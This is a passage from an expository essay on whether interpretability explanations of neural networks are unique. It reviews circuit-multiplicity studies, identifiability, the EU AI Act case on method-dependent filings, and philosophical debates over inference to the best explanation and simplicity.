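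The note recommends reporting how much an effect varies as well as its average. High variation does not always indicate a problem, however. Trying many ways of dividing up the data also creates the same multiple-testing problem as in the dead salmon study, so a division chosen after looking at the results needs to be tested on new inputs.

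## When the evidence fits several explanations equally well

The search for a carrying step in Llama's arithmetic would also have succeeded with methods of addition that give wrong answers, so its success wasn't evidence for the correct method over those. Philosophers call it underdetermination when incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Premise 3 of the inference to the best explanation is then false, because an available rival explains the evidence as well as H does.

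Often the problem is temporary. Three hypotheses fitted a thousand readings of the invented head, but a single ablation experiment then gave reasons to prefer one. How long the problem lasts depends partly on the available tools. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell which by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet reveals it at once. Hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish form an equivalence class, which a new kind of test may split.

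In other cases, no amount of data could decide between the explanations. In Newton's physics, every measurement would come out the same whether the whole universe was at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant speed. In interpretability, the standard of success can also leave explanations tied. If two explanations of a small network score perfectly on every input and every permitted intervention, there is no more data to collect, and only a stricter standard or a new kind of intervention could separate them.

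Some apparent rivals are really one explanation in two notations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions. They treat the two as incompatible theories. Many physicists would say that they are one theory, since there is a recipe for translating between them. For neural networks there is a more practical test, which is whether the two explanations ever disagree about an intermediate step. Consider "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

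- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas are rival explanations, whereas swapping the labels 0 and 1 at an intermediate step would only change the notation. In the upper formula, the step "a OR b" gives 0 for the inputs 0, 0 and 1 for the inputs 1, 1. In the lower one, both intermediate steps give 0 for both pairs, so their results don't distinguish the two.

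### What makes an explanation unique

A question is identifiable if the evidence allows only one answer, up to harmless differences of notation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise for neural networks. The researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. Each explanation e then has an average error:

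L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest error. Identifiability therefore depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the network.

Suppose that either of two neurons, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer. The researcher can remove one, both or neither, and each explanation predicts what will happen to the answer:

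| Removed | "A does it" | "B does it" | "Either is enough" | The network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | right | right | right | right |
| A | wrong | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right | right |
| A and B | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

If the only question is what the intact network does, all three explanations make no mistakes. If the researcher asks all four questions but admits only explanations that name a single neuron, "A does it" and "B does it" tie with one mistake each. "Either is enough" fits best only if the researcher asks about the removals and allows explanations with two pathways. But A may normally produce the behavior, with B taking over when A is missing. This explanation is not in the table and predicts the same four answers, so the researcher would have to measure what B contributes in the intact network to test it.

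*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of ties between explanations. The first is underspecification, where the class of explanations is too permissive for the questions asked. Unrestricted alignment maps, which could fit any algorithm to any network, are an extreme case. The remedy is to restrict the class, for example by limiting how complicated a map or probe may be. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient, like A and B. Restricting the class would only hide one of the pathways, so the remedy is to ask richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

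Dropping the awkward questions solves neither problem. An explanation that answers every question correctly will still do so after some are removed, so a shorter list can't narrow the set of explanations and may widen it.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the field's usual criteria identify a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to let them search all or nearly all of the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

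Researchers can look for an explanation from either end. They can find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute, or they can write down an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues did both, and found more than one answer at all four stages:

| Stage | What counted as success | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | It gives the right outputs with everything else removed | 85 |
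| Reading of a circuit | Every neuron gets a logic gate that is consistent with its activations | 536 per circuit, on average |
| Algorithm | Interventions on the algorithm and the network always have matching results | both of the two they tried |
| Location of an algorithm | The same test, for each possible set of neurons | 159 for the two algorithms together |

The 85 circuits had 45,543 readings in total. A single neuron can have more than one. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only 2. The test rejects a reading only if it makes some later step impossible to explain, so if other neurons already supply both OR and AND, either reading of this one will pass.

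When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but there was no clear further reduction beyond four functions.

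These totals probably overstate the number of different mechanisms. A circuit passes if it gives the right outputs on its own, so adding a useless neuron to a working circuit may produce what counts as another circuit. And if two neurons carry the same value, the same algorithm can be located in either one. I wouldn't be much troubled if all 45,543 readings differed only in these ways.

 The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they are different ways of computing XOR and both passed the strictest of the tests.

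XOR also has only four possible pairs of inputs, which limits the questions we can ask about it. Language models allow far more questions but have far more parts. Méloux and colleagues took a step in that direction by training a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Many circuits in one language model

Nobody can list every possible circuit in a language model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its parts, and a circuit can be any selection of them. Researchers instead run an automatic search several times and compare the results.

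Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits that perform the indirect-object task, penalizing the reuse of connections from earlier circuits. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, where random selection would give about 46. Across 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 929 connections, and only 11 appeared in all of them.

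Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, unlike backups that respond only to damage. Their results give some reason to doubt this. The 11 shared connections scored over 90 per cent by themselves, so they may account for most of the performance of all 20 circuits. Removing the smaller of the two circuits from the model leaves more than 90 per cent of the other one in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 per cent, which is no better than guessing. An independent second pathway should have prevented that drop. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the connections outside both circuits interfere.

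They also looked for a core that every circuit needs. The smallest working circuit they found is right 86.7 per cent of the time and has three connections, leading from the input through the first layer of neurons and head 10.7 to the output. When they banned all three connections, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good ones when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. So whether the core looks indispensable depends on whether the two orders count as one task or two.

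Head 10.7 is an odd choice for this role, because in the intact model it lowers the logit of the right name. The findings of McDougall and colleagues suggest how it could succeed alone. With the connections that guide its attention cut, the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence and lowers the logit of every name in it. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the logit of "John" would fall further. If that is what happens, the circuit gets the right answer through a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use, and its success in isolation would be poor evidence of how the intact model works.

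### Different circuits, same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words. Four versions of the task each used words of a different frequency, from rare to very common, and a fifth used a mixture. For each version, the researchers extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, for a total of 75 circuits.

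In the largest model, nearly all the variation between circuits for words of different frequencies came from repeating the search, although the models had at first seemed to use different circuits for rare and common words. Two circuits for different frequencies shared 37 per cent of their combined connections on average, while two circuits for the *same* frequency shared only 38.5 per cent.

If the connections that seemed specific to rare words were specialized, they should help mainly with rare words. To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five versions and added those that seemed specific to one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the version the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97 per cent as much. In the other models, the gain on the other versions was between 81 and 96 per cent as large.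 Connections that appeared in at least three of the five versions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except perhaps in the smallest model, where the estimate was too unstable to use. Activation patching between versions worked almost as well as patching within one.

A failure to find specialization means little if the tests couldn't have detected it, so the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, use a table it had memorized. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used separate parts for the two rules. In all six, the same procedure found circuits with little overlap, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the original result much more convincing, although a real model's mechanisms may be less separated than those of a network built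 for this test.

Makou and colleagues found that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can do the same job. They caution that this doesn't show the model contains several independent pathways. Showing that would require removing several circuits in a targeted way. So the evidence so far points more clearly to underspecification than to overdetermination.

### Alternatives when the model is unsure

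Researchers can test every subset of a small enough group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and patched in their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, the model then favored the intermediate answer.

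Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin for the right answer was less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where the margin was larger.

Simple arithmetic may account for much of this. Suppose each neuron shifts the balance by 1 logit. If the right answer leads by 3 logits, any four neurons will overturn it, and 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If it leads by 7, overturning it takes eight neurons, and 12 neurons can't contain two separate groups of eight. The effects in the experiment did add up roughly like this. The number of alternatives may therefore reflect how close the model was to switching answers, not how many mechanisms it has. The pattern is tentative, because Yavuz chose the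 cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the confident cases involved different questions.

### Results that depend on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, measured the faithfulness of published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, and found that small changes in how they performed the ablation often changed the scores significantly. A faithfulness score therefore depends on how the circuit is tested as well as on the circuit itself.

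More recent studies provide examples. Yavuz found that setting 12 neurons in a small model to zero cut its preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model relied on, rather than information about a particular city. Makou and colleagues compared two rules for scoring a circuit. The strict rule keeps only the selected connections, while the lenient one keeps all the outgoing connections of any part that has at least one selected. For the connections shared by all five versions of the task, switching to the lenient rule raised the largest model's accuracy by 85 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that a popular search method gives different circuits depending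 on the order in which it visits the heads in a layer, although that order doesn't affect the model's computation.

### Filing an explanation with a regulator

Such choices matter more when somebody has to rely on the result. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's "general logic". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considers a provider that bases part of this filing on a circuit. The filing would be worth little if a second competent analyst, with the same system and software, would have filed something incompatible.

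Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task by combining seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the quantity that the search tries to preserve
- how to replace the activations of removed connections
- where the replacement values come from
- how to score a circuit
- how good a score a circuit needs
- the wording of the prompts
- which prompts to sample

Every option came from a published implementation. (One of the seven search objectives in the software didn't run at all, so Mahale left it out.) That left 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how many parts take part. The main result is the probability that two combinations, picked at random, give different statements:

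flip rate = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all statements] / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of combinations that give a particular statement, and N is the total number of combinations. The flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent of combinations, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 per cent, attributed it to late layers. Mahale proposes that a statement should be fit to file only if a large enough share of the defensible combinations agree on it. The most common statement falls well short of even the most lenient threshold in the study, 80 per cent. Standardizing the scoring method, the most influential single choice, would lower the flip rate only to 59.4 per cent.

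Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and a tiny circuit naturally leads to a different description from one that covers a third of the network. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and asked only which layers dominate, the flip rate dropped to 27.1 per cent, so more than a quarter of pairs still differed on where in the model the behaviour is located. Random circuits scored 38.2 per cent on the same comparison, so the search does better than chance. The circuits with at least 5,000 connections all led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size.

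### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale also responds to Makou and colleagues. If different circuits were just samples of one mechanism, they should get the same examples right and wrong. In Mahale's study, pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but circuits that are often right will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

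Kappa was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The smallest circuits were right on about 51 per cent of examples, and guessing would get 50. They are failed explanations rather than equally good ones, so we would expect their answers to be unrelated. The largest circuits were right on about 95 per cent. Two circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 91 per cent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated, and these agreed on 92 per cent. Two slightly inaccurate copies of the same mechanism could easily produce that result.

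The same arithmetic weakens one of the arguments on the other side. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples in the four larger models. Their circuits were right on 88 to 96 per cent of examples on average, so circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent. On this measure the two studies may hardly differ. Patching and adding connections from one version of the task to another gave better evidence that the circuits are interchangeable, but Mahale ran neither test.

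The studies mostly measure different things. Makou and colleagues used one method, varied the words, and compared circuits that nearly all did the task well. Mahale compared different methods on the same task and included many circuits that barely did it. Different methods could pick out different fragments of a single mechanism and still lead to contradictory statements about the model. Those contradictions would be a problem for a regulator whether the model has one mechanism or several. Interpretability researchers would want to know which it has, and could find out by taking Mahale's more accurate circuits and testing whether adding connections from one improves another.

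### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

Neuroscientists ran a similar comparison with human analysts. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published the results of giving the same brain scans to 70 teams. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes the scans, which came from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a certain brain region was related to some feature of the gambles.

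No two teams analysed the data in the same way. According to the figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6 per cent on some questions to 84 per cent on another. On the most divided question, 26 teams said yes and 44 said no. The teams' maps of brain activity were often much more alike than their answers, because two similar maps can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Combining many teams' maps also revealed activity that most of them shared.

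Mahale's statements may exaggerate disagreement in a similar way, since the program has to label a circuit "early" or "late" even when the balance between layers is close. But the circuits themselves also overlapped very little, with a median of 4 per cent, so cut-offs can't fully explain the disagreement. The 70 teams also had only the scans they were given, whereas interpretability researchers whose analyses disagree can run another intervention.

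### Reporting every explanation that survives

When a task is not identifiable, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class, or an estimate of it, instead of one arbitrary member. If a search finds that neuron A and neuron B are each sufficient, the report would list both. For circuits, Makou and colleagues suggest a modest version of this, which is to run the search at least three times and keep the connections that appear in most runs. Mahale suggests publishing the list of defensible settings, the program that turns circuits into statements, and the share of settings that agree.

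Repeated searches take a lot of computing. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU hours to extract their 75 circuits, and their largest model is tiny by current standards. Some other checks take much less computing, because researchers can reuse saved activations to see how much a result varies from sample to sample.

A complete list may also be useless to a reader, because people can follow only a handful of interacting parts at once and can't learn much from 45,543 interpretations of an XOR network. If a report gives only what all the explanations share, that part may not explain anything. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, the connections common to all five versions of the task gave only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy, while those shared by at least three versions gave nearly all of it.

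The level of agreement depends on which candidates someone chooses to list. A provider could raise it by leaving out awkward settings, and a critic could lower it by adding poor ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that its framework can't prevent this, and asks researchers to state their choices so that readers can recognize a short list of candidates as an assumption. Even a list compiled in good faith contains only what the search can express. For example, the circuits of Makou and colleagues consist of connections between whole components and don't distinguish between positions in the text. If a model handled rare and common words differently by using the same connections at different positions, none of the 75 circuits would show the difference.

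## What makes one explanation better than another

When several explanations pass the same tests, scientists usually report the one that seems simplest, covers the most cases or makes the best sense of the details. Premise 3 of the inference to the best explanation depends on such judgements, because it compares how well the rivals explain the evidence, not just whether they fit it. So it matters whether these qualities make an explanation more likely to be true or only more appealing.

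### The likeliest and the loveliest explanation

Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, pointed out that "best" has two meanings. The best explanation could be the likeliest, meaning the one most probably true, or what Lipton calls the loveliest, meaning the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly true but gives us very little understanding. Similarly, in interpretability, the claim that a model gets plurals right because it has a mechanism for plurals is hard to deny but doesn't teach us much.

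The advice to infer the likeliest explanation is nearly empty, because someone who already knew which explanation was likeliest wouldn't need it. Lipton compares it to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals. He proposes instead that scientists judge how likely a hypothesis is by its loveliness, meaning how much understanding it would give.

Lipton defended this account of how scientists reason partly by using inference to the best explanation. The hypotheses that scientists judge most likely also tend to be the ones that would explain the most, which would be a strange coincidence if explanatory quality weren't guiding their judgement. A critic can reply that something else is guiding it, such as the success of precise predictions. These are improbable in advance, so by probability theory alone they give strong support when they come true.

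Even if scientists do reason this way, they may be wrong to. Lipton asked, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" He answered that, given Hume's sceptical argument, the success of every other inductive method is just as mysterious. That defence is weak in interpretability, where there is a more specific reason for doubt. Training adjusts a network to produce good outputs, and usually does not reward mechanisms that people would find illuminating.

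### A list of virtues, with formulas

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out a framework for comparing explanations of neural networks. The virtues it looks for in an explanation come from four sources: Bayesian probability theory, Thomas Kuhn's work on how scientists choose between theories, the physicist David Deutsch's account of good explanations, and the tradition of Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in which explaining something means deriving it from a general law.

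The Bayesian formulas come from Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, who wanted to know why people value some explanations more than others. Here E is an explanation, x is all the data, and xᵢ is a single observation:

accuracy = P(x | E)

descriptiveness = sum over all i of log P(xᵢ | E)

co-explanation = log P(x | E) − descriptiveness

Descriptiveness measures how well the explanation predicts each observation by itself. Co-explanation measures how much better it predicts them together.

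Suppose two attention heads are each active on half of all inputs, and always on the same ones. On one account, each head has its own independent cause. On the other, they have a common cause, such as an earlier part of the network that activates both. With logarithms to base 2, which give answers in bits, an input on which both heads are active yields these scores:

| | Independent causes | Common cause |
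|---|---|---|
| Probability that both are active | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Descriptiveness | −2 bits | −2 bits |
| Co-explanation | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Log accuracy | −2 bits | −1 bit |

Both accounts predict each head equally well, so they differ only in co-explanation, by log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit, which doubles the odds in favour of the common cause. An input on which both heads are inactive also adds one bit, so after ten inputs on which the heads match, the data are 1,024 times as probable on the common-cause account as on its rival.

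A high score doesn't identify the cause, though. If the first head activates the second, the joint probability is also 0.5 and the gain is again one bit. A researcher would have to ablate the first head and see whether the second still becomes active.

The score also depends on the choice of variables, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out with a medical example. Suppose the researcher records whether the first head is active and whether the two heads agree, instead of recording each head separately. On the common-cause account, agreement is certain, so descriptiveness rises to −1 bit and co-explanation falls to zero. The account still scores one bit higher than its rival, but that bit now counts as descriptiveness. Interpretability researchers often rotate activations into new coordinates, and that alone may raise or lower an account's co-explanation.

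Researchers can also assess an explanation before they have any data, by working out how it would score on average in a world where it was true:

precision = average of log P(x | E) over the data that E would produce

Power is the same average for descriptiveness, and unification is the same average for co-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's printed formulas leave out that E produces the data, but their description in words includes it. The common-cause account rules out two of the four combinations of active and inactive heads, so its precision is −1 bit, compared with −2 bits for its rival. Similarly, "dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall".

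The framework takes consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness from Kuhn. A consistent explanation contains no contradictions. A fruitful one gives a high probability to observations that nobody had made when it was proposed, as general relativity did for the bending of starlight that astronomers measured during the 1919 eclipse. Simplicity has three versions, and lower is better for each. Parsimony is the number of entities that an explanation postulates, conciseness is the length of its description in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it.

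The virtues associated with Deutsch are being falsifiable, an idea he took from Karl Popper, and being hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes when Persephone visits Hades and her mother Demeter grieves. This is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and the seasons in Australia refute it. But it is easy to vary, because other gods with other quarrels would do just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary, because every detail contributes to the prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

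log accuracy − complexity

which means that no small edit improves the score. The formula needs a stricter reading than this to exclude the myth. Replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither the accuracy nor the complexity, so the myth could be on a plateau where no small edit helps. An explanation should count as hard to vary only if small edits make it worse.

For the networks that multiply permutations, the explanation in terms of arrows is harder to vary than the one in terms of cosets, because it leaves much less freedom in choosing each neuron's numbers.

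The last virtue is appeal to a general law. It is a law that a gas expands if someone heats it and keeps the pressure the same. If everyone on a certain school board happened to be bald, that would also be a true generalization, but only a coincidence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. To show why, they use the example of a complete record of a network's calculations on a given input, which they call the straightforward explanation. It is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, but it is as complicated as the network, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, since small changes to single weights usually make no difference to the network's performance.

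### How four methods compare

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then asked how far four interpretability methods take these virtues into account:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering similar inputs or activations | Falsifiable, and researchers can control its simplicity | Gives no causal mechanism, and is often inaccurate for complex models |
| Sparse autoencoders | Aim for accuracy and simplicity, and face tests on new data | May be ad hoc and easy to vary |
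| Circuit analysis | Gives causal, falsifiable explanations | Poor at unification, co-explanation and general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly, and usually need a causal mechanism | Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models |

Sparse autoencoders are easy to vary because a researcher could freely change some of their directions with almost no effect on the model's output. Researchers also tend to add directions without a clear reason. Circuit analysis does badly on unification because researchers usually study one task at a time and don't favor explanations that cover two related tasks with the same parts. Such explanations are possible, since models reuse induction heads for many tasks.

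Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed level of accuracy, are rated highest. Jaburi helped apply them to the permutation networks, so the rating is not independent. The two authors assigned the ratings by their own judgement, on a three-level scale. The ratings mostly concern what a method rewards, and a method that rewards simplicity may still produce complicated explanations.

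Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the field neglects simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. Researchers do try to make circuits small and autoencoders sparse, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that the field hasn't agreed on what simplicity is. They also compare listing all the features in a model, without finding general laws, to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved.

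### Measures of simplicity disagree

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a reliable indicator of truth. Calling simplicity a virtue therefore assumes that simplicity reliably indicates truth, which is the claim that most needs an argument. It is also unclear which kind of simplicity the argument should be about. Sober's *Ockham's Razor* (2026) treats the rule in favour of simpler theories as a family of different principles.

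The difficulty appears in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own example, that we should prefer Copernicus's astronomy to Ptolemy's because it is simpler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, Copernicus did need fewer epicycles (circles upon circles that adjust a planet's path) and fewer adjustable numbers. But these are parts of the theory's apparatus, and the theory doesn't postulate fewer objects in the world. So Copernicus's theory is more elegant but not more parsimonious, if parsimony is measured by how many things a theory says exist.

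Parsimony and conciseness can also rank sparse autoencoders differently. Suppose one autoencoder represents an activation with 10 directions from a set of 1,000, and another uses 8 from a set of a million. The second description is more parsimonious because it uses fewer directions. But identifying each direction takes about 10 bits in the first set and about 20 in the second. Ignoring the strengths of the directions, the first description takes about 100 bits and the second about 160, so the first is more concise.

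Ayonrinde had earlier worked with others on autoencoders that minimize description length instead of the number of active directions. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this avoided needlessly splitting one direction into several, gave a principled way to choose the total number of directions, and ensured a unique explanation. These are good practical reasons to prefer concise descriptions, but they don't show that a more concise description is closer to what the network does. Description length also depends on the language used, and Lipton mentions a suspicion that simplicity is a property of how people formulate a hypothesis, not of the hypothesis itself.

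### Whether explanatory power is evidence

Bayes' rule helps to separate the virtues that need a defence from those that don't. Wojtowicz and DeDeo rewrite it as a sum:

log P(E | x) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + log P(E) + a constant

The constant doesn't affect comparisons because it is the same for every explanation. Descriptiveness and co-explanation add up to the log probability of the data, so they count as evidence under the ordinary rules of probability. Simplicity, power and unification don't depend on the data, so they can matter only through P(E), the probability of the explanation before seeing the data. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that power can be a vice as well as a virtue, because the world may be less predictable than the explanation implies.

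They use the sum to show how reasoning goes wrong when people give one term too much weight. Conspiracy theories are often very good at co-explanation because a hidden plot can connect facts that otherwise look unrelated. But they need more and more assumptions to explain contrary evidence and the cover-up. An interpretability researcher who explains every correlation between parts by a hidden common cause risks a similar mistake.

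A more radical objection is that explanatory power is never evidence in its own right. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, state it as an equation. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the claim that H would explain O if both were true. Then

P(H | O and E) = P(H | O)

In their example, O is that someone got lung cancer after the age of 50, and H is that the person had smoked heavily before then. If 70 per cent of such patients had been heavy smokers, the probability of H is 0.7. Learning that smoking would explain the cancer gives no reason to raise it. (The figure is invented, but the argument works with any figure.)

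The same reasoning applies to a network. Suppose a head is active in 90 per cent of the runs in which a model answers "Maria". If a researcher has seen only the answer, the probability that the head was active is 0.9, whether the head causes the answer or only accompanies it. The difference matters when somebody intervenes, as Roche and Sober say of smoking. Persuading people to stop smoking should reduce cancer if smoking causes it, but not if a gene causes both the craving and the cancer, as the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested.

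McCain and Poston reply in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations* that explanations can make a belief more stable. In their example, Sally and Tom draw ten balls at random from an urn of 1,000, and five are blue. Both conclude that the next ball has a 50 per cent chance of being blue. Sally also knows that the balls would explode if the two colours were present in unequal numbers. If the next ten balls are all blue, Tom should change his estimate, but Sally should not. Roche and Sober (2014) answer in *Explanatoriness and evidence* that Sally's estimate is more stable only because she knows about the explosion, and that having an explanation adds nothing further. McCain and Poston hold that knowing this causal fact is the same as having the explanation.

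Roche and Sober say that once we have taken into account that a theory, such as Newton's, implies an observation, we should not raise its probability again because it explains the observation. McCain and Poston agree, but say that this only forbids counting the same fact twice, since in some cases knowing that the theory implies the observation already amounts to having the explanation. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, likewise argues that explanatory power can matter in itself, even if it matters because of a person's background opinions.

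Both sides therefore agree that a hypothesis should get no extra credit for its explanatory power once the probabilities are calculated correctly. This rule is useful in interpretability, but researchers can seldom calculate how probable their results would be if a proposed mechanism were real. They have to think through how the mechanism would produce those results, which is explanatory reasoning even if the final formula has no separate term for it.

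### Whether it is a distinct kind of inference

Norton denies that inferences to the best explanation have anything special in common. Philosophers have several incompatible accounts of what an explanation is, and attempts to say what makes one explanation better than another introduce further undefined terms. Paul Thagard, for example, proposed three criteria in the 1970s: how many classes of facts a theory explains, how simple it is, and how closely it resembles accepted explanations. Each criterion itself needed explaining, and Thagard had no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

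Ayonrinde and Jaburi's longer list has the same problem. Where accuracy conflicts with simplicity, they recommend looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, which are those that can't become simpler without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming more complex. Many explanations can be on that frontier, and the framework doesn't provide a way to choose among them.

Norton's best case against Lipton is Lipton's own most fully developed example, Ignaz Semmelweis's work on childbed fever in the 1840s. Semmelweis noticed that the fever killed many more women in one of a Vienna hospital's two maternity divisions than in the other. Medical students came to the division with more deaths straight from performing autopsies. When Semmelweis had them disinfect their hands, the difference disappeared. Lipton describes this as a search for the best explanation of the contrast between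 the divisions. Norton says it applies John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which doesn't require anyone to judge which explanation is loveliest. Under that method, if two situations differ in only one respect, and the outcome differs too, then that respect is the cause.

Activation patching closely resembles Mill's method, since a researcher changes one activation, keeps everything else the same and compares the outputs. Norton's description therefore seems adequate for the claim that a head affects the answer. Researchers still have to compare hypotheses to find out what role the head plays, though Norton could account for that comparison without loveliness too. On his view, someone who defends the coset account has an evidential debt, because nothing in that account supports an assumption about why the neurons use the particular numbers they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would describe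 the advantage of an account without this debt as being hard to vary, but Norton's description also makes clear what evidence the defender should look for.

### Explanations that are mirror images

Even a perfect measure of simplicity would sometimes fail to pick a winner. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises the case of two minimal explanations that a symmetry of the network turns into each other. Take neurons A and B from the earlier example, each sufficient for the right answer, and suppose that their incoming and outgoing weights are exactly the same. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, but turns "A does it" into "B does it". The two explanations are equally long, postulate equally many entities and fit equally well. If V is any measure of quality that doesn't depend on the neurons' names,

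V("A does it") = V("B does it")

Choosing the neuron with the lower number would break the tie arbitrarily, because the numbering has nothing to do with how the network works. Real neurons are seldom exact copies, so one explanation will usually score slightly higher, but a tiny difference in score is a poor reason to believe that only one of the neurons matters.

A preference for simplicity can also mislead. On the intact network, "A does it" fits as well as "either is enough" and is shorter, so choosing the minimal explanation would mean choosing the false one. Correcting this mistake would take further interventions rather than a better definition of simplicity. The problem also occurs outside invented cases, since Méloux and colleagues selected circuits in small networks for both faithfulness and minimality, and many incompatible ones remained.

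### Whether training favours simple mechanisms

Roche and Sober say that legitimate appeals to simplicity in science rest on empirical assumptions. For neural networks, one such assumption might be that training tends to produce simple solutions. If it does, a simple explanation of a trained network is more likely to be true, even before anyone tests it.

There is good evidence that neural networks are biased toward simplicity. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave small networks random weights and recorded which function of seven binary inputs each one computed. Simple functions turned up far more often than complicated ones. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data that could be classified by either a simple feature or a complicated one, and the networks relied almost entirely on the simple feature. Networks can still learn complicated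 things when the data require it. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers can memorize completely random labels.

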